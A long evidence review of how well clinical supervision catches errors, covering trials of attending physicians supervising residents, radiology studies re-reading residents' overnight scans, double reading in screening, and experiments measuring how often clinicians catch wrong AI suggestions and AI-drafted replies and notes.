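The evidence is more favourable for surgery and other invasive procedures. An earlier review of patient safety by Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor linked supervision to a lower risk of death and other adverse outcomes in such procedures, as they report in *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* (2017). In a 2012 review, Farnan and colleagues also favoured closer supervision. According to *Evaluation of Anesthesiology Residents' Supervision Skills*, the operating-room studies in that review found that closer supervision either reduced complications, deaths and pain after surgery or had no effect on them. DARE's *A systematic review* (2013), an independent appraisal of Farnan's review, advises caution because the studies were of limited quality and the search may have missed some.

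Snowdon and colleagues (2017) reviewed 17 studies of whether supervising doctors, nurses and other health workers makes care more effective. Supervision improved the process of care, such as how closely staff followed guidelines, in 12 of the 14 studies that measured it. It improved patients' health in only three of the six that measured it. Only three of the studies were randomised.

The effects of supervising trainee doctors more closely depend on the setting. In a 1998 study of five emergency departments by Sox and colleagues, care complied with guidelines 64% of the time under direct supervision and 55% without it. Claridge and colleagues (2011) found that teams with an attending physician in the hospital were more likely to follow the protocol for deciding which patients with a damaged spleen could avoid surgery. In outpatient clinics, Pozen and Bonnet (1976) found that closer supervision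 had no effect on care or patients' health. The first two studies relied on past medical records, and supervised teams may simply keep better records.

Snowdon and colleagues draw two lessons from the studies that found an improvement. Supervisors need an accurate picture of what the trainee did, and they do better when they focus on a specific task than on the trainee's practice in general. Three studies of resuscitation illustrate both. Supervisors reviewed each attempt with the team afterwards, using data from a device that recorded the rate and depth of chest compressions. Later attempts were better, even though the supervisor did not have to be present during the resuscitation. But the device also gave the team live feedback, which may account for some of the improvement. The reviews also came after the event, so they were training rather than sign-off.

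### Presence and inspection

An attending on a round can listen to a patient's lungs or accept the resident's report that they are clear, and only listening to them inspects the raw data. Finn and colleagues randomised whether the attending joined the round but let the attending decide what to examine. Their result therefore averages over attendings who may have examined every patient or mostly relied on residents' reports.

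Kerlin's trial came closer to testing inspection, because the unit expected its night-time intensivists to examine every new patient in person. They reported evaluating four new patients on a typical night. But they also took over primary responsibility for every patient in the unit, so the trial tested their presence, examinations and direct treatment together, and the effect of the examinations alone can't be determined from the result.

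This difference may help explain why supervision looks more useful in surgery than on the ward. A supervising surgeon sees the incision and can take over at once. On a ward round, much of what matters happened earlier, when the resident examined the patient or read the test results, so an attending who is present can still miss it all. No trial has tested this explanation directly, and operations differ from ward care in many other ways, including how quickly a mistake does harm.

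Two trials of remote specialists fit Snowdon's point about a specific focus, although they involved whole ICU teams and not only trainees. In TELESCOPE, according to the research institute ISGlobal, 15 of 30 Brazilian ICUs held daily rounds with an experienced intensivist by telemedicine. In ERIC, a trial in and around Berlin, remote specialists worked on a set list of performance measures. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, written for TELESCOPE's successor, reports that adherence to the measures rose in ERIC, while there was no comparable gain in the process of care in TELESCOPE. Neither trial improved clinical outcomes. The two programmes differed in too many ways to credit the list for the better adherence in ERIC.

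The checks already in standard care also limit what these trials can show about sign-off. Suppose that closer supervision in Finn's trial really did prevent 15% of errors, and did so only by catching them. It then caught 15% of the errors that would otherwise have got past the residents, the nurses, the pharmacists and the attending's afternoon review. We still wouldn't know whether the afternoon review was stopping most errors or almost none. A hospital that took the trial as proof that supervision is useless, and dropped the afternoon review, would have no evidence for doing so.

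To learn what inspection adds, researchers have to record what supervisors find when they look for themselves. Some observational studies of attendings have done this with patients and medical images.

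## Observational studies of supervising physicians: raw data, speed and caseload

In *Supervision in the outpatient clinic*, Gennis and Gennis (1993) compared attendings' judgments before and after they saw the patient. After hearing the resident present the case, the attending recorded a view of the diagnosis, the treatment, the severity of the illness and the resident's performance. The attending then evaluated the patient in person and recorded all four again.

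After seeing the patients, the attendings judged them more seriously ill and rated the residents lower. They often changed the diagnosis or the management. They considered the visit valuable for managing the patient in 27% of cases and for teaching in 18%. The visits also doubled the time the attendings spent on supervision.

### What attendings learn from seeing the patient

In this design, the same attending judges the same patient twice, so differences between closely and loosely supervised patients can't explain the result, as they could in most supervision studies. Kilminster and Jolly (2000), in *Effective supervision in clinical practice settings*, call the trial strong evidence for direct supervision, but note that it was not randomised and that the changes in treatment were often minor.

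The 27% is also the attendings' own opinion of their visits. Attendings in Finn's randomised trial thought well of joining rounds even though the error count was inconclusive. A visit can also be valuable because it settles a doubt, so the 27% is not an error rate. Finally, the attendings had extra time as well as an examination before their second judgement, and a few more minutes thinking about the resident's account might have changed some of the diagnoses too.

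The lower ratings may matter more than the changed diagnoses. If the lower ratings were more accurate, an attending who only hears presentations will overrate the residents. In Lijo's search model, a reviewer who overrates the author stops checking too early, and then finds too few errors to correct that impression.

Residents have reasons to give a flattering account of themselves. Kilminster and Jolly describe research in which medical students found one-to-one consultations risky and tried to appear competent, and they see "compelling evidence" that postgraduate trainees do the same. Supervisors can also hide errors. In another study they review, supervisors who wanted to protect interns' confidence corrected them covertly, sometimes by reframing a question so that the wrong answer became right. This may protect the patient, but the intern may never learn of the mistake, and anyone counting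 the errors that attendings catch would probably miss it.

Piquette and colleagues studied simulated emergencies in which fellows supervised residents. Fellows who supervised from a distance had to rely on the resident for information about the patient, and they made worse decisions when the resident misinterpreted the clinical findings. Distant supervision also took more mental effort, which seemed to leave the fellows less capacity for teaching. The study was qualitative, so it did not measure how often residents' errors spread to their supervisors.

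Direct contact doesn't always make patients look sicker. *Clinical supervision of the initial interview* compared the charts of 78 psychiatric outpatients whose first evaluation by a resident was directly supervised with those of 78 whose resident had traditional supervision. The directly supervised patients received less pathological diagnoses, and in the early intake period, more than twice as many of them stayed in treatment or finished a successful short course. The researchers picked the charts at random, but this didn't randomize which patients got direct supervision, so those who seemed likely to do well could have received it more often.

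The emergency-department study by Sox and colleagues, which found better compliance with guidelines under direct supervision, is much larger. According to Kilminster and Jolly, it covered all of the more than 3,000 patients who came to five Harvard teaching hospitals over seven months with one of six problems, such as chest pain, head injury or a cut hand. The residents did not know the purpose of the study. After adjustment for the mix of cases, direct supervision helped residents at every level of training, with both urgent and less urgent cases.

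Still, the study did not assign patients at random or control for the attending's specialty. An attending trained in emergency medicine might both see more patients in person and know the guidelines better. Snowdon and colleagues report that, among the 1,386 patients whose satisfaction was measured, those whose resident had direct supervision were no more satisfied.

Emergency care also provides contrary evidence. AHRQ PSNet's *Resident supervision and patient safety* (2016) summarises a retrospective study in which Van Leer and colleagues found no difference in adverse outcomes between teams led by senior residents and teams led by attendings. They counted morbidity and mortality cases, which are rare and serious. Most of the errors that an attending corrects would never have led to such a case, so this result is compatible with the better compliance that Sox and colleagues found.

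### Re-reading the night's scans

In many teaching hospitals, a radiology resident interprets urgent scans overnight and writes a provisional report. The next morning, an attending looks at the same images and confirms or amends the report. The attending works from the raw data, and the final report shows where the two disagreed.

Doctors on the wards seldom wait for the attending, though. In a French national survey, *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report*, 49.3% of physicians said they used the preliminary report while awaiting validation by a senior doctor. Another 34.1% used it but contacted the resident with questions, and 14.8% regarded it as the final version. Only 1.7% waited until a senior radiologist had validated it. The attending must therefore approve the final report but not the treatment that patients get overnight, for which the review is only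 oversight in ACGME's sense.

*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) covered 21 consecutive nights at a large hospital trust in Nottingham, England. Eleven residents reported 993 CT and MRI examinations, and 48 attendings reviewed them. The attendings disagreed with 144 reports (14.5%). Most of the differences were minor, but 56 (5.6% of all examinations) could have altered the patient's management. Eighteen of those were major, meaning the resident had missed a critical finding that would change treatment.

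Attendings disagreed with 21.6% of reports on the chest, abdomen and pelvis, and with 5.4% of those on blood vessels. The disagreement rate did not vary detectably with the resident's seniority. Dean and colleagues suggest that senior residents may take on harder scans and draw firmer conclusions, which would give attendings more to disagree with.

Yang, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*, studied risk factors for such discrepancies in 1,132 patients at a South Korean hospital. They found them in 64 patients (5.6%). In 30 of these patients, the discrepancy involved a potentially life-threatening finding, such as active bleeding or a ruptured organ. Residents misread ten of the 52 bowel obstructions (19%), compared with 14 of the 222 cases of active bleeding (6%). They mistook six of the ten obstructions for paralytic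 ileus, in which the bowel stops moving although nothing blocks it. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a discrepancy were about 2.5 times as high for patients with bowel obstruction, though this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Second-year residents had the highest discrepancy rate in that hospital, at 8.3%, compared with 5.3% for first-years and 3.4% for third-years. A senior resident had helped the first-years with 77 of their 187 cases. Being able to ask someone before the report went out may have lowered the first-years' rate, although the numbers are small and their cases may have been easier.

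The two hospitals' overall rates are not comparable because the residents in South Korea answered other doctors' telephone questions, whereas Dean and colleagues counted any difference an attending found in a written report.

Most of the serious discrepancies in both hospitals were omissions. In Nottingham, 45 of the 56 potentially management-altering discrepancies were findings missing from the resident's report, and the other 11 were findings the resident saw but misjudged. Yang and colleagues attributed 23 of their 30 important cases to failures of perception. An attending who read only the report would have had almost no chance of catching most of these errors, however carefully they read it. This is the best evidence here for the raw-data condition, and it applies equally to a clinical note drafted by an AI scribe.

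A check that catches an error late can still delay treatment. Of the 64 patients with discrepancies in South Korea, 18 had delayed surgery and 15 had a delayed interventional procedure. Dean and colleagues found no documented harm when they checked the records of their discrepant cases two years later, and they think prompt morning review may be the reason.

### Why a discrepancy rate is not a catch rate

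A discrepancy rate is the share of reports that the reviewer changes. Like any rejection rate, it depends on how often the author makes errors, how often the reviewer catches them, and the reviewer's own mistakes. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, warns that people often misunderstand the terms "error" and "discrepancy".

The 5.6% rate of potentially management-altering discrepancies in Nottingham is consistent with very different numbers of missed errors. Assuming the attendings were right about all 56 discrepancies, if they caught 90% of such errors, the residents made about 62 and the attendings missed six. If they caught only half, the residents made 112 and the attendings missed 56.

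Comparing two reports can't reveal errors that both readers missed, and those are the errors that would settle the matter. The two-year follow-up in Nottingham didn't cover them either, because it included only the cases in which the attending had disagreed with the resident. A tumour that both had overlooked would have been in one of the other 849 examinations, which were not followed up.

The attending may also be the one who is wrong. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* (Crone, VanZant and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the second reading was more accurate about 90.5% of the time. Two studies reviewed in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) found the same in 84% and 90% of cases with a final diagnosis or other reference standard. The second readers were mostly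 specialists re-reading scans from other hospitals, not attendings checking their own residents. If the same proportions held in Nottingham, between five and nine of the 56 serious changes made the report worse.

The seriousness of a discrepancy is a matter of judgment. In *Discrepancies between primary and secondary interpretations of pediatric nuclear medicine imaging examinations*, a fellow classified 80 reports as meaningfully changed, and more experienced physicians downgraded 21 of them. In Nottingham, a single fourth-year radiology resident classified all 144 discrepancies as minor, significant or major.

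Many studies of re-reading treat the second reader as correct by definition. Geijer and Geijer note this problem in studies where a sub-specialist re-reads a generalist's scan, since the sub-specialist's report is also the standard for judging the first one. They excluded residents' reports from their review because they considered the value of having a specialist check them "hardly debatable". They are probably right that it has some value, but a hospital deciding how many attendings to pay for this work also needs to know how much value it has.

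Measuring a catch rate requires a source of truth other than the reviewer. Yang and colleagues came closer than most by judging the residents against the patient's clinical outcome as well as the attending's report. An operation can expose a mistake that both readers made, but only 493 of the 1,132 patients had surgery, an interventional procedure or an endoscopy. The others had medical treatment and follow-up, which can leave a wrong diagnosis undetected. The study also scored only the residents against this standard, so it gives no catch rate for the attendings.

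Another approach is to have someone else check both reports. Howlett, Drinkwater and colleagues designed a British audit of emergency abdominal scans this way, with separate discrepancy rates for the provisional reports and the senior doctors' addenda. A separate rate for the addenda is useful because second readers can also miss things. In an earlier French study of 177 trauma patients, included in Geijer and Geijer's review, a second reader found 157 injuries that the first had missed, in 85 of the patients, but missed injuries in 14 patients.

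### Reading with and without the first verdict

An attending who has read the resident's report before looking at the scan may look mainly where the report points. Crone and colleagues cite pooled figures, apparently from a meta-analysis of CT studies by Wu and colleagues, in which second readers reported major discrepancies in 2.0% of cases when they had seen the first report and in 12.1% when they had not. These figures compare different studies, not the same readers under both conditions. Geijer and Geijer's classification of re-reading shows that second readers in clinical practice usually know the first report, while blinded re-reading is mainly a research method. Researchers may choose harder scans and count discrepancies more strictly, so blinding could account for only part of the sixfold gap.

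Breast cancer screening is a fairer comparison. Two specialists read each woman's mammograms, and either can recommend recalling her for more tests. The specialists are colleagues of similar standing rather than a trainee and a supervisor, but the second reader is in much the same position as a reviewer who can see someone else's verdict.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader was blind to the first reader's decision. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader wanted a recall, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader did not want a recall, the second recommended one in 2.3% of cases, whether or not they could see the first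 reader's decision.

Seeing the first reader's verdict therefore seems to have led second readers to recall more women unnecessarily, but not to miss more cancers. The programme detected cancer in 0.88% of women with blinding and 0.86% without, a difference easily explained by chance. One likely reason is that second readers learn little from a decision not to recall. First readers passed about 95% of women, so the second reader expects a normal result before seeing any verdict. A recall is rare enough to make the second reader look again at something they might have dismissed.

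Blinding can't explain all of the drop in the recall rate. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind (5.09% against 5.35%), even though they made their decisions before the second reader did, so the centres must have differed in other ways. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar drop in recalls when they looked only at six centres that used both methods.

Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in which the screening programme did catch a larger share of cancers with blinded reading (83%) than without it (76%). Biopsies of harmless tissue also increased with blinding. One kind rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens and another from 4.7 to 5.9. All the English centres used arbitration when readers disagreed, but the Dutch programme did not. This may explain the different results, since an arbitrator can reject false alarms that independent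 readers raise.

Even readers who can't see each other's reports tend to miss the same things. Geijer and Geijer's review includes several studies that measured the sensitivity of one reader and of two independent readers. The table converts these sensitivities into miss rates. It compares them with the miss rate two readers would have if their misses were unrelated and a finding counted as caught when either reported it.

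| | One reader missed | Two would miss if independent | Two readers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 67% | 45% | 54% |
| Lung nodules on CT (20 cases) | 50% | 25% | 37% |
| Lung nodules on low-dose CT (9 patients) | 36% | 13% | 21% |
| Breast MRI | 20% | 4% | 9% |

The breast MRI readers each missed 20% of cancers. Together they missed 9%, more than twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The second reader therefore caught only about 55% of the cancers the first had missed, compared with 80% of all cancers. A catch rate measured on ordinary errors would likewise overstate what a second reviewer catches, because the errors the first reviewer misses are harder to spot.

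In the chest X-ray study, two readers who worked separately found 46% of the lung cancers between them. Two who read the films together and agreed on a report found 37%, only slightly more than the 33% found by one reader alone. But the separate readers also raised false alarms on 13% of the films without cancer, compared with 8% for the readers who worked together.

### What closer checking costs supervisors

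Looking at raw data takes time that attendings may not have. Kellogg Insight, from Northwestern University's business school, describes a study in which a researcher followed emergency physicians at two institutions for hundreds of hours. Attendings in the teaching hospital spent about nine minutes of every hour supervising. They spent as much time in patients' rooms as attendings in the emergency department without residents, but less on tasks such as ordering tests and calling other providers, which they probably left to the residents.

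If residents present six cases an hour, nine minutes allows 90 seconds for each. The time doubled when the attendings in Gennis and Gennis's clinic saw every patient, and the same increase here would bring it to 18 minutes an hour. The researchers did not directly measure the quality of care, so the study can't show whether nine minutes is enough.

At the clinic, 27% of visits to patients were valuable for management. If seeing the patient took five minutes on top of hearing the case, attendings spent about 19 extra minutes for each valuable visit. That is little time to prevent a wrong treatment but a lot to make a trivial adjustment. Supervision may also save some of that time by reducing testing, since Kilminster and Jolly cite a study in which residents ordered more tests when they had less supervision.

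Radiology departments face the same trade-off on a larger scale. Geijer and Geijer report that in Norway, double reading about a third of all examinations took an estimated 20–25% of working hours in the departments that did it. At that rate, double reading every examination would take well over half of working hours. They suggest double reading only selected, high-risk types of examination, which is similar to spending most of the time on the riskiest outputs in the search model.

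Discrepancy rates alone don't show where the risk is, because a low rate can mean either that residents rarely make mistakes or that attendings miss the same things. In Nottingham, 8.3% of the scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis had a discrepancy that could alter management, compared with 4.5% of brain and head scans and 1.1% of blood-vessel scans. A department that stopped reviewing its blood-vessel scans because of their low rate might be removing the check from a type of scan that needs a better one.

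A hospital also can't count on attendings to direct their attention well by themselves. In the ward study by Gilchrist and colleagues, either an impressive or an unimpressive performance could lead an attending to check a resident's work afterwards. When attendings changed their minds about a resident's competence, they did not always change how they supervised.

### Residents reading alone through the night

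The Nottingham study also has figures on caseload and fatigue, but only for the residents who wrote the reports, not the attendings who checked them. Dean and colleagues sorted the 993 examinations by the hour in which the resident reported them. Over the 21 nights, the hourly totals ranged from 18 scans between 8 and 9 p.m. to 135 between 11 p.m. and midnight. During the busiest hours, residents were also planning scans and taking urgent calls.

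The discrepancy rate hardly changed in the busiest hours. Adding up the hourly figures gives 14.7% for the three busiest, from 10 p.m. to 1 a.m., and 14.4% for the rest of the night. The rate of discrepancies that could alter management was 5.6% in both periods. There was also no sign of growing fatigue, as the overall rate was 14.8% before 2 a.m. and 14.1% afterwards, although Dean and colleagues say comparable studies have found more errors late in the shift.

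Three weeks of scans is too little data to rule out a moderate effect of workload. Allowing for chance, the discrepancy rate in the busiest hours could be anywhere from about four percentage points lower to five points higher than in the other hours. The mix of scans may also have changed over the night. If more of the difficult trauma cases arrived in the quiet hours, they could have hidden a real effect.

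The attendings' behaviour could also have hidden a rise in residents' errors overnight. If attendings reviewed each night's scans in order and grew less careful as they went, they would have caught a smaller share of the errors from the early morning, when tired residents were making more. The discrepancy rate could then have stayed flat while the escape rate rose. Dean and colleagues recorded the time of each resident's report but not how long attendings spent on their reviews, so their data can't be used to test this.

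## Experiments with clinicians reviewing AI advice and drafts

Nobody can say how many errors the attendings in Nottingham missed, because nobody knew beforehand which reports were wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by picking cases whose right answers they know and attaching wrong AI output to some of them. The catch rate is the share of cases with wrong output in which clinicians still reach the right answer.

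To learn whether the AI caused a mistake, researchers also need to know what the clinician would have done alone. Many therefore have the same clinicians read the same cases with and without the AI, some weeks apart. They call it a "negative consultation" when a clinician who was right alone adopts the AI's wrong answer. Counting these cases slightly overstates the AI's influence, since clinicians sometimes change their minds between readings anyway.

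Radiologists in a 2023 mammography experiment were far less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, with an AI suggestion beside each one. HealthITAnalytics reports that the suggestions were right for the ten training cases and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

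These figures compare cases where the AI's suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong. They don't compare reading with AI to reading alone, so part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. The catch rates are still low, since the very experienced readers ended up with a wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

### Errors in drafts

Primary care physicians in the United States receive almost 50 electronic patient messages a day, according to Biro and Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, and some health systems use AI to draft the replies. Their team gave 20 of these physicians 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained an error. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third understated the urgency of a possible blood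 clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent care, as a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that physicians missed 66.6% of the errors on average. Four of the 18 drafts were wrong, and only one physician caught all four. The escape rate, meaning the share of all drafts that were wrong and passed review, was about 15%.

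Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each wrong draft unedited, and at least 65% missed each error. For each error, then, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in, so logs of edits are not proof of checking.

The child's message described textbook signs of ketoacidosis, yet only five of the 20 physicians flagged the omission, even though they had the raw data in front of them. The study had no comparison group writing replies from scratch, so some physicians might have missed the diagnosis without a draft too.

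Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Medical Economics quotes the researchers' suggestion that vigilance may have fallen because most drafts were fine. More than one draft in five was wrong, though, which should have been enough to make a reviewer suspicious. But the physicians could learn the error rate only from the errors they noticed, like the over-trusting reviewer in Lijo's search model.

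Biro and Ratwani also describe a simulation in which two AI scribes listened to 11 scripted consultations, each acted out by two teams. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, spread across 31 of the notes, and omissions were the most common type. Physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

Human review of notes can work well, however. *For the record*, a review article on AI documentation tools, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors may be easier to find than a scribe's omissions, because speech recognition often leaves a wrong word on the page that a reader can see makes no sense.

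### Missed cancers and false alarms

Mammography allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of error, because an AI can miss a tumour or flag harmless tissue. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the English screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, with 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 false alarms.

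When the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But on cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

Oddly, false alarms from AI may make readers more accurate. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read without AI. With AI, only two did, although the screen showed three prompts. The prompts had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

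The readers may instead have become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, when all of them used the AI. That alone would have led them to find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms, and the study can't fully separate this from the AI's influence.

Eye-tracking showed that, on the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixated 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 without. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, takes this as evidence that their visual search contracted (*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). But a 6% fall in the fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections, so some readers probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it.

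### When the AI is nearly always right

Experiments with many AI errors need few cases to measure how often clinicians catch them, but they are of little use for measuring whether AI helps overall, which requires a more ordinary mix of cases. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, and distinguished cancer from healthy tissue better with AI than without. Pesapane also cites a study, published a week after Taib's in the same journal, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

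The most detailed favourable evidence comes from lung pathology. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists each diagnose 658 cases with and without AI, in random order and four weeks apart, which produced 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. All eight pathologists improved, and the median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds. Pathologists who were right without AI adopted a wrong AI diagnosis in only 12 pairs (0.2%).

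These pathologists were not good at resisting bad advice. The AI was wrong in only 120 of the readings with AI (2.3%), but the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of them. Their catch rate of 22% was among the lowest in these experiments.

| | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Clinicians right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 30% | 20% |
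| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers | 30% | 46% |
| Biro and Ratwani, drafted messages | 22% | 33% |
| Taib and colleagues, cancers the AI missed | 47% (all errors) | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues, false alarms | 47% (all errors) | 39% |
| Guo and colleagues, lung pathology | 2.3% | 22% |

Harm was low in lung pathology because the AI seldom made mistakes and, when it did, the pathologists were usually wrong without it too. Pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 93 readings, and in 81 of these the pathologist had also misdiagnosed the case alone. In at most 39 readings, a pathologist who was right alone saw a wrong AI diagnosis. In 12 of these, or at least 31%, the pathologist switched from the right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one.

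The pathologists lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They made about 437 wrong diagnoses with AI, and the AI was also wrong in 94 of those cases. In the other 340 or so, they rejected a correct AI diagnosis, a false rejection rate of about 7%. Accepting every AI diagnosis unread would have given 97.7% accuracy on this set, six percentage points higher than the pathologists reached with AI.

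Still, removing the pathologists would be rash. The trial took place at a single hospital, which had also supplied slides for training the model. The same model did much worse on a task outside the trial, predicting from the main tumour whether a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Among 300 consecutive patients whose cancer had not spread, it wrongly predicted spread in 95. If pathologists caught only 22% of those errors, they would miss about 74. A hospital therefore can't assume that a reviewer who does little harm when the AI is accurate will provide much protection when it is inaccurate.

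AI assistance also made the pathologists agree with each other more. Their agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.76 on a standard measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Guo and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it largely is, since accuracy rose too, but it also makes a second pathologist less useful as a check.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI

The available experiments give surprisingly little support to Pesapane's advice that trainees form their own reading before they open the AI's output. Pesapane describes this as the lowest-effort protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

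In a Milan study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after making their own initial judgement, they changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases.

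The two rates measure slightly different things. When readers saw the AI's rating first, some who "followed" it would have given the same wrong rating alone, so 36.1% overstates the AI's influence. The 33.9% rate counts only readers who abandoned a right answer. Judging first doesn't seem to have helped much, but there were so few cases that the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) also compared the two orders, this time for diagnosis with AI. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Clinicians did not clearly outperform the AI working alone in either order.

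Reading order may matter less here than in breast screening because the same person makes both judgements. In English screening, an arbitrator settles disagreements between the two readers. A radiologist who sees the AI's rating after giving their own can change their answer, which removes the disagreement. Judging first might be a stronger safeguard if the software kept the original answer and required a reason for changing it, but the Milan figures can't show whether that would work.

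Showing where the AI found something suspicious had a larger effect in Milan. With these visual explanations, both rates fell to about 17%, according to *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* in Human-AI Coevolution. This may be because the explanations sent readers back to the image, where they could see that the evidence was weak. But visual explanations don't always solve the problem. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), described by Bokov and colleagues, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

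### Time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, directly tested the effect of time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The percentage matters because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a common sequencing method. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), the expert had been right without the AI but followed it to the wrong side. Nineteen of these errors happened with the countdown and 19 without it.

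Time pressure did increase average reliance on the AI, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). If an expert would estimate 20% alone and the AI estimates 40%, the final estimate is 29.6% with reliance of 0.48 and 30.8% with reliance of 0.54. Both are on the wrong side of the threshold if the truth is 20%. A small increase in reliance can therefore make estimates worse without adding many errors of the kind the researchers counted.

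Those errors missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But each group had only 19 errors, and their sizes varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The finding on frequency is also uncertain because, allowing for chance, the countdown could have raised or lowered the 7% rate by about four percentage points. Pathologists normally make these estimates at a glance, so a ten-second limit may not have restricted them much. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pressure in real laboratories comes from the number of cases, not a countdown on each one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the search model's prediction that a tight time limit lets far more errors through.

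The 7% also can't be compared with the catch rates in the table, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right. If, for example, the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, the same 38 errors would be 27% of the estimates made with wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%, which may seem reassuringly low for the same reason.

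AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts followed the AI across the 25% threshold, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right only 29 times. A hospital that tracked only the average error would have missed that many of the changes that could affect a patient's test were for the worse.

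### Accountability for accuracy and for speed

Thomas Dratsch, lead author of the mammography experiment, suggested that automation bias would decrease if users felt accountable for their own decisions (RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*). Neither his experiment nor those on drafted messages, tumour cells or lung pathology tested this. Participants in these experiments may have checked less carefully than they would at work because they weren't responsible for real patients, or more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

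Any test would need to specify what reviewers are accountable for. Physicians have a reason to read a draft closely if they are held responsible for wrong replies to patients, but they have a reason to send it without reading it closely if they are judged on their number of unread messages. In practice they usually face both pressures, along with legal liability, which may or may not affect how they read.

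In Lijo's search model, a higher penalty for missed errors and greater pressure for speed can cancel out. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and a manager's targets double the burden of each minute spent reviewing, the reviewer stops after 8.8 minutes instead of 12.3, exactly as they would if they bore only half the consequences of missed errors. Only the ratio between the penalty and the pressure matters in the model, so a hospital that doubles both should expect no change in the catch rate.

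### Whether it matters who gave the advice

The evidence on trainees is more useful for AI sign-off if clinicians treat an AI's mistakes much as they treat a colleague's. Gaube and colleagues (2021) tested whether the label makes a difference by giving clinicians advice written entirely by people and telling them that some of it came from an AI. According to Roy and colleagues' summary, wrong advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried.

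This is consistent with the simulated emergencies in which residents' misreadings misled distant supervisors. It suggests that clinicians follow wrong advice from people as well as from AI, and that a hospital's experience with misleading case presentations is relevant to misleading AI summaries.

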